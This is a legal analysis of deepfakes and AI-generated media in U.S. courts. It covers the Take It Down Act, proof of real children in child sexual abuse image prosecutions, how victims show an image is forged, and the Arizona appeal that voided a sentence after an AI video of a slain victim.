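The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person online without permission, whether they are real or fake. When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must prove four things for either kind of image:

- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
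- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

For an authentic image, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant obtained or created it in circumstances where he knew, or should have known, that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For what the Act calls a digital forgery, they must prove instead that the person did not consent to its publication. If the person is under 18, the defendant must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child.

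A digital forgery can come from AI, other software or "any other computer-generated or technological means", so the former husband would gain nothing by saying he had pasted the face on by hand. Saying the picture was real would not help him much either, because the Act also makes it a crime to publish a private photograph of her.

Even under the Act, jurors might still be sure that he posted a humiliating picture without her permission but unable to decide whether it was real. They must agree unanimously on the elements of a crime, and Congress put the offences for real and forged images in separate paragraphs, so a judge would probably tell them to agree on one. Prosecutors could argue that the first offence covers fakes too, because the word "authentic" appears only in its heading and its operative text covers any "intimate visual depiction". However, that offence requires a reasonable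 expectation of privacy, which is an awkward test to apply to a scene that never took place. Congress could have avoided the difficulty by writing one offence covering both real and forged images.

The definition of a forgery causes a different difficulty, because it covers only images that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, would find indistinguishable from authentic pictures. A crude fake is the easiest kind for a victim to prove false, but it may fall outside the Act because it is crude, even if it humiliates her.

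A victim who only wants the image removed has to show much less. Since May 2026, the platforms the Act covers have had to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. She must identify the image and state her good-faith belief that it was published without consent, but she doesn't have to establish whether it is real. She should first record the page's address, the account name and the date, because the platform's copy may be the best evidence of who published it.

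### When prosecutors must prove that a child is real

The law on sexual images of children has faced a similar question of proof. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban such images even when they are not legally obscene, mainly because children are abused to make them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, because an image made without a real child records no abuse. The government had warned that computer-generated images would make it hard to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

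Congress tried again in 2003. The current definition covers a computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor, but most defendants can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to make it. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court had expressed serious doubts about making defendants prove that their speech is lawful, so prosecutors are safer if they prove that a real child was used. The table sets out the main possibilities in federal law.

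| Image | Must prosecutors prove a real child? |
|---|---|
| Photograph or video of actual abuse | Yes |
| Sexual image altered to show an identifiable child | Yes, but they need not prove that any abuse took place or establish the child's name |
| Wholly artificial image that looks real | Not under the 2003 text, but a conviction without that proof would be open to constitutional challenge |
| Obscene image of any kind, including a drawing | No |

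The child pornography charge against Koppenhaver covered only images of real children. The AI images showed adult celebrities as children, so there may have been no real child to identify, and prosecutors charged them as obscene. To find an image obscene, jurors must decide that it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious value. Even then, the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. A federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that decision in *United States v. Anderegg* (2025) to dismiss a charge of possessing AI-generated images, but let the charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed the dismissal.

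To prove that a child in an image is real, prosecutors often match the image to a child whom police have already identified. An officer who has met the child can then testify, so the child does not have to appear in court. The age of a file can also prove that the child is real, because an image that police had on record in 2012 cannot have come from a recent generator. These methods do not work for a newly made image of an unknown child.

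In that situation, prosecutors have been able to rely on the image itself. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), an appeals court held that they did not need an expert because jurors could still tell real images from virtual ones. The recent experiments suggest that this is no longer a fair assumption. A defendant with photographs of real abuse can now claim that AI generated them, and jurors looking only at the photographs have a much weaker basis for rejecting the claim. Prosecutors should be ready with evidence about the files, such as camera metadata or messages about how the defendant obtained them.

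Altered images of an identifiable child are easier to prosecute, because the child can be found and the *Ashcroft* decision left that part of the ban alone. Most appeals courts to consider that part have upheld it. The American Bazaar describes a case in which two boys, aged 14 at the time, combined pictures of girls they knew with sexual material involving adults. They admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls. A court gave them six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $12,000 towards therapy for the girls.

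An altered picture of a classmate that shows nudity without sexual conduct may not meet the federal definition of child pornography. The Take It Down Act can cover such a picture, but only when someone publishes it, so the Act does not apply to a boy who makes one and keeps it on his phone.

### How a victim shows that an image of her is false

A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake usually has to testify both that she is recognisable in the image, because these offences protect identifiable people, and that the image is not really of her. These statements are consistent if the face is hers and the body isn't, but a lawyer can make them sound evasive in cross-examination.

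Her denial is good evidence that she never posed for such a picture and was never in the room it shows. But she cannot rule out from memory that somebody filmed her secretly, for instance while she was asleep. A woman who says that an image is false would look for details that do not match, unlike the victim in *State v. Amyda*, who recognised details that did.

The best comparison is usually the photograph the forger started from. If the face in the fake has the same expression, lighting and stray lock of hair as the victim's yearbook portrait, the fake almost certainly came from that portrait. Jurors can see the match for themselves, and the victim doesn't have to show them anything private. The boys had taken the girls' pictures from school photographs, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls, so some of the girls or their families could probably have found the originals. Police may also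 find the originals on the suspect's phone, which would help prove who made the fake.

This comparison works less well when the forger has trained a generator on many pictures of the victim. The generator can then show her with a new expression and from a new angle, so no single photograph will match the image. A folder of her pictures on the suspect's computer, or the instructions he typed into the generator, would be stronger evidence than her testimony about the image.

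Without either, she may have to compare her body with the one in the picture. A scar or birthmark missing from the image can be convincing if she had it at the time and poor image quality or editing cannot explain its absence. But proving that she had the mark may mean showing strangers a part of her body that she went to court to keep private. A doctor or nurse could describe the mark instead, or the judge could let only the lawyers and jurors see a photograph of it. For images of children, federal law already requires the government or the court to keep the material, and the defence must examine it there. An adult would normally have to ask the judge for a protective order.

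A defendant who disputes only his purpose, as Cole's lawyer seemed to be doing, can agree before trial that the material is fake, and the prosecution should usually accept. The victim would then not have to testify about her body, though she would still have to testify about the harm and her lack of consent if he disputed them. If he insists that the image is real, his lawyer may ask whether she has ever taken similar pictures. Federal Rule 412, which limits evidence about a victim's other sexual behaviour in cases of alleged sexual misconduct, might bar that question, but courts would first have to decide that the rule applies to a prosecution for publishing an image.

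A civil suit requires less proof, since the victim only has to persuade the jury that her account is more likely true than not. Law360's *Fla. Jury Rules In Favor Of Megan Thee Stallion Over Deepfake* (2025) reports that a federal jury in Florida awarded the rapper $75,000 against Milagro Cooper, an online personality, for defamation, emotional distress and promoting an altered sexual depiction. The trial lasted eight days, and few victims could pay lawyers for a case of that length.

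## State v. Horcasitas: an AI video of the victim at sentencing

The video in *State v. Horcasitas* showed an AI recreation of Christopher Pelkey addressing the judge who was about to sentence the man who had killed him. Everyone in the courtroom knew that AI had made the video, and its opening lines disclosed this. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals held that the judge's reliance on the video had still made the sentencing unfair. The panel wrote that no Arizona court had ruled on such a video before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it was probably the first such video used in any American courtroom.

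The shooting followed a road-rage confrontation in November 2021. Both drivers had stopped at a red light, and Pelkey, who was 37, got out of his truck and walked towards Gabriel Horcasitas's car, according to The Copper Courier. Horcasitas shot him and later claimed self-defence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the first jury's guilty verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025.

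### The video and the sentence

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had to prepare a victim impact statement, which tells the sentencing judge about the harm a crime has caused. The Washington Post's *Sister creates AI video of slain brother to address his killer* (2025) reports that the victims' attorney had advised the family to "try to bring him to life". Wales wrote the whole script herself, from her brother's point of view, and she and her husband, who works in technology, used AI to recreate his face and voice to deliver it. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes her as saying that the goal was "to make the judge cry".

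She played the video at the hearing on 1 May 2025, after ten people had spoken. The judge had also received nearly 50 written statements and seen a photo slideshow, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. The video ran for nearly four minutes and mixed real footage of Pelkey with the AI likeness, which introduced itself as a "version" of him that AI had recreated from his picture and voice profile. In the script, Pelkey thanks the judge, says he believes in forgiveness, and tells Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. He calls the video "a true representation" of who he was, as opposed to "how the courtroom portrayed" him.

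Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He felt that it "was genuine" and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character other speakers had described. He acknowledged that the family wanted the maximum sentence and said they had let Pelkey speak from the heart as they saw it, adding, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

The judge then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, remarking that this was more than the State had asked for. Prosecutors had requested nine years and the defence seven. Ten and a half years is Arizona's presumptive, or standard, term for the offence. It was also the maximum in this case, because a judge can exceed the presumptive term only if there are aggravating factors, and prosecutors had alleged none.

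Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment and received more than two years for it. Prosecutors had asked for the two sentences to run one after the other, which would have totaled more than eleven years, but Lang let them run at the same time.

### Why impact statements face looser rules

The rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing. By then the jury has decided guilt, and the judge has to choose a punishment within a range, which requires broad information about the offender and the harm. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to rely on information that the rules would have kept out of a trial.

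The Court was more cautious when juries were deciding whether to impose the death penalty, and in *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) it barred victim impact statements from those hearings. It changed course in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), where a man had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter. The woman's mother had told the jury that her surviving grandson cried for his mother and sister. The Court held that the Constitution does not forbid such testimony, though testimony so prejudicial that it makes the proceedings fundamentally unfair still violates due process.

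That left each state to decide whether to allow impact statements and what they may contain. Mind Matters (2025) observes that many or most states let families make all kinds of emotional appeals, and that Rule 403, on unfair prejudice, and its state equivalents do little or nothing to restrict them. One limit from *Booth* survives in death penalty cases, where relatives may not tell the jury which sentence they want. Horcasitas did not face the death penalty, so his victim's family could ask for any sentence.

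Arizona's constitution gives crime victims a right to be heard at sentencing. Under a state statute, a victim who exercises this right is not a witness and cannot be cross-examined. The victim does not have to show the statement to either side beforehand, although both sides may respond to it afterwards. Jessica Gattuso, the family's lawyer, said that victims in Arizona can give their statements in any digital format.

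The defence therefore had no right to see the video in advance. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), Wales says that the judge and everyone else connected with the case first saw it in the courtroom. Gattuso, however, had already watched it. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* reports that she hesitated when Wales called her about the video the night before the hearing, but supported playing it once she had seen it.

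### The appeal

Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours, but he had not objected when Wales played the video. In Arizona, a defendant who does not object at the hearing can win on appeal only by showing fundamental error, which is a mistake so serious that it undermined the foundation of his case, took away a right essential to his defence, or made a fair proceeding impossible. He must usually also show that the mistake prejudiced him. Objecting would have been awkward, because the defence had no warning of the video and it contained a message of forgiveness, which a lawyer asking for a short sentence might well have welcomed.

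On appeal, Horcasitas argued that a lifelike recreation gave imagined words an "authority and authenticity" that had affected the judge. The State answered that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and it reflected what she believed he would have said. It also matched something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read aloud at the hearing. The docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026) shows that Wales and two other victims filed their own brief. The State and the victims contended that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

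The three judges disagreed. They compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about the murder of a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and the court thought they came close to being unfairly prejudicial. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that "the AI video crossed that line". The photographs recorded a real moment, whereas the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

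The same reasoning explains why the panel allowed the real footage. Pelkey did say and do what the clips show, even if a family chooses the most flattering ones and a slideshow with music can move a judge to tears. Lang could learn something about Pelkey from how he laughed or talked in the clips, but not from the likeness's tone of voice, because software had produced it to suit a script.

Six weeks earlier, the Arizona Supreme Court had restated the due process test for sentencing in another manslaughter case (LAW.co, *State of Arizona v. Diondra Sharrelle Howard*, 2026). A defendant must show that the judge relied on materially false or misleading information. Howard lost because she could not identify any. Horcasitas, however, could cite a video that attributed to the victim words he had never said, and the judge's praise for it from the bench. The panel could not determine exactly how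 the video had affected the sentence but wrote that "there is no question it played a role".

The ruling depended heavily on Lang's candour. If he had thanked the family for the video and imposed the same term without saying more, Horcasitas would have had much less proof that the judge relied on it. Judges who want to protect their sentences from appeal may decide not to say what moved them, which would make similar cases harder to detect.

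### Whether the video hurt Horcasitas

The prejudice finding is the weakest part of the decision. The likeness forgave Horcasitas and did not ask for a long sentence, so it is odd that the video should have lengthened his sentence. One explanation is that it made Pelkey more sympathetic, and a judge who felt his loss more keenly might punish more severely. But Lang had also heard from ten speakers who loved Pelkey, some of them angry, and they may have had the same effect without any AI. The video could even have helped Horcasitas by encouraging the judge to run the two sentences concurrently.

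Arizona's legal test does not require anyone to settle this. A defendant who wants a new sentence has to show that the judge could reasonably have imposed a lighter one without the error. That was easy to show here because prosecutors had themselves proposed a lighter sentence for the manslaughter. It would have been much harder to show that the judge probably would have been more lenient.

### Why the disclosure did not cure the error

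The panel was concerned about whose opinion the video contained. A label saying "made with AI" would only have corrected a mistake about how the video was made, and Lang had made no such mistake. The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what he actually thought, and that "no disclaimer could cure that error". Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, describes this as a problem of attribution.

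The disclosure was also incomplete. As reported, it covered the use of AI for the picture and voice but not who had written the script. A viewer who knew little about the technology could have thought that a program had studied Pelkey's messages and worked out what he would say. The claim to be "a true representation" encouraged the judge to take the words as Pelkey's. The State answered that everybody knew Wales had made the video, and Lang's remark about the family's view of Pelkey suggests that he knew.

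The judge may have known this and still responded as if Pelkey had spoken. He attributed "his obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" to Pelkey, and nobody can know whether Pelkey would have forgiven his killer. Pelkey's brother read the court something Pelkey had written, which might show that he was a forgiving person, but he presumably wrote it before he met Horcasitas. Wales could honestly say she believed Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas, and the judge could give that belief whatever weight he thought it deserved. The video made it seem that Pelkey actually had forgiven him.

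The panel probably went too far in ruling out every disclaimer. Wales could have kept a caption on the screen throughout, saying that she had written the words and that her brother had never spoken them, and she could have cut the line about a true representation. These changes would have removed most of the false attribution, though perhaps not the emotional effect of seeing a familiar face. The panel did not have such a video before it, but its wording makes it hard for an Arizona judge to allow one.

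### Would the sister's own reading be any different?

Wales accepts the ruling but disputes the criticism behind it. She told Gault that no jury saw the video, which the family made after the guilty verdict, and that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes, however, that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. When the court resentences Horcasitas, Wales intends to deliver the script in person. She said only "the delivery method" of her brother's message will change.

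The appeal concerned only the sentence, so the fact that no jury saw the video does not answer it. Her point about reading the script is much stronger. If she may read every word to the judge herself, it is fair to ask what the ruling protects Horcasitas from.

Part of the difference is in the content. "He would have forgiven you" is his sister's statement about Pelkey, and a listener can discount it because she loved him and cannot be sure. "I forgive you", in his voice, is a statement he never made. With a perfect disclaimer, the two would convey the same information and differ only in effect. But the video also showed a calm, sincere face, and because people ordinarily treat a speaker's face and voice as evidence of what he feels, the delivery itself added false content.

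The line about the courtroom's portrayal of Pelkey shows the difference most clearly. Horcasitas had claimed self-defence, so the trial was partly about whether Pelkey had been threatening. When Wales says that the trial gave the wrong impression of her brother, the judge hears a relative disagreeing with the defence, whereas in the video Pelkey himself seemed to contradict the defence.

The table shows how the panel's reasoning seems to apply to other ways of presenting the same message. The panel decided only the points in the third and last rows.

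| What the judge sees or hears | Whose words they are | Likely result in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| The sister says what she thinks he would have said | Hers, and openly hers | Allowed |
| The sister reads the script as "I", in his person | Hers, spoken as his | Probably allowed, because the judge can see who is speaking |
| An AI likeness delivers her script | Hers, presented as his | Not allowed |
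| An AI copy of his voice reads a letter he really wrote | His, but he never spoke them aloud | Unsettled |
| Real footage of him | His | Allowed |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the panel's reasoning. The words would be just as imaginary as in the video, and an accomplished reader could move a judge just as much. The reading is defensible because Wales would be standing there, reminding everyone in the room that the words are hers. This safeguard is real, but it is a matter of degree. The letter in the fourth row raises the opposite question, because every word would be authentic and only the sound would be artificial. A family could avoid the risk by having a relative read the letter, as Pelkey's brother did.

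*Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, Libertarian Guide's repost of an essay from the magazine Reason, defends AI victim impact statements. It starts from Justice O'Connor's description in *Payne* of impact statements as giving "a quick glimpse of the life" that the defendant ended, and argues that an AI statement builds on this purpose. Photographs and home videos serve that purpose well because they show the life itself. But an AI likeness speaking lines someone wrote after the death shows how a sister remembers the victim, which she can convey in person.

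The ruling may also treat the two sides differently, because it rests on the defendant's right to due process, which the prosecution does not have. If Horcasitas had played an AI likeness of a dead relative pleading for mercy, the State would have had to object that the video was unreliable, with no constitutional argument to support it. Judges should apply the same rule to both sides. Otherwise a victim's family would have to watch the kind of video they are not allowed to present.

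### Research on the effect of impact statements

Maura Grossman, a researcher on law and AI, saw no major legal or ethical problem with the Pelkey video. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that she told NPR its impact was limited because a judge saw it, not a jury. The appeal judges were less confident that a judge can resist such a video, although the photographs in *Rose* had gone to a jury, which decides death sentences in Arizona.

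Studies of ordinary impact statements give some support to both views. In 1994, Robert Davis and Barbara Smith published an experiment on nearly 300 felony victims whose cases were before a Bronx court. Staff prepared written impact statements for only some of the victims, and the statements had no detectable effect on the sentences. Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise (2011) showed mock jurors a recorded death penalty hearing, with or without testimony from the victim's family. Those who saw the testimony were more likely to choose a death sentence.

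The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The Bronx judges were professionals with a written report in the file, while the mock jurors were lay people watching a grieving relative. Lang was a professional watching a video, so neither result applies directly to him. Neither study used AI or tested a message of forgiveness. A useful experiment would give judges the same case and the same script in three forms: read by the sister, delivered by a labelled AI likeness, and delivered by an AI likeness with a caption naming the sister as the author. If judges imposed the same sentences in all three versions, the panel's concern about disclaimers would look exaggerated.

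### The new sentencing

The conviction stands, and only the manslaughter sentence has to be decided again. In early October 2026 the resentencing hearing had no firm date, and no new sentence or further appeal seems to have been reported since. Gault reports that Lang will conduct the hearing. Lang cannot impose a longer sentence, because ten and a half years was already the maximum, but he could impose the same term again if he bases it on other information.

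Sending the case back to the same judge is a doubtful remedy for this error. In a 2005 study, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases and found that many could not disregard information they knew was inadmissible. Lang has seen the video, and he will probably remember her brother's face saying the words when Wales reads the script. A different judge would not have that memory but would also not have heard the trial, and under *Howard* a newly assigned judge does not have to read the trial transcripts before sentencing.

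It would be better to settle such disputes before the video is played. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who helped write a rival deepfake rule, suggested that opposing lawyers should see AI-generated material first so they can raise objections with the judge, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. In Arizona this would require changing the statute that lets victims keep their statements private until the hearing. Early review also has a flaw when the same judge will pass sentence, because watching the video to decide whether to exclude it would expose the judge to it anyway. The judge could instead rule from the script and a written description, or ask a colleague to decide.

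Courts could also let families show such a video without affecting the sentence by playing it after the judge has announced the term. Wales said that making the likeness was healing for her family, and they would keep that benefit. But she has said openly that she meant to sway the judge, which a video played after sentencing could not do. She thinks victims' families should have every opportunity to convey a life of 37 years in a two-hour hearing, and she compares the resistance to AI with the courts' early doubts about photography. Courts accepted photographs because a camera records what was in front of it, but the likeness of her brother did not record anything he said.
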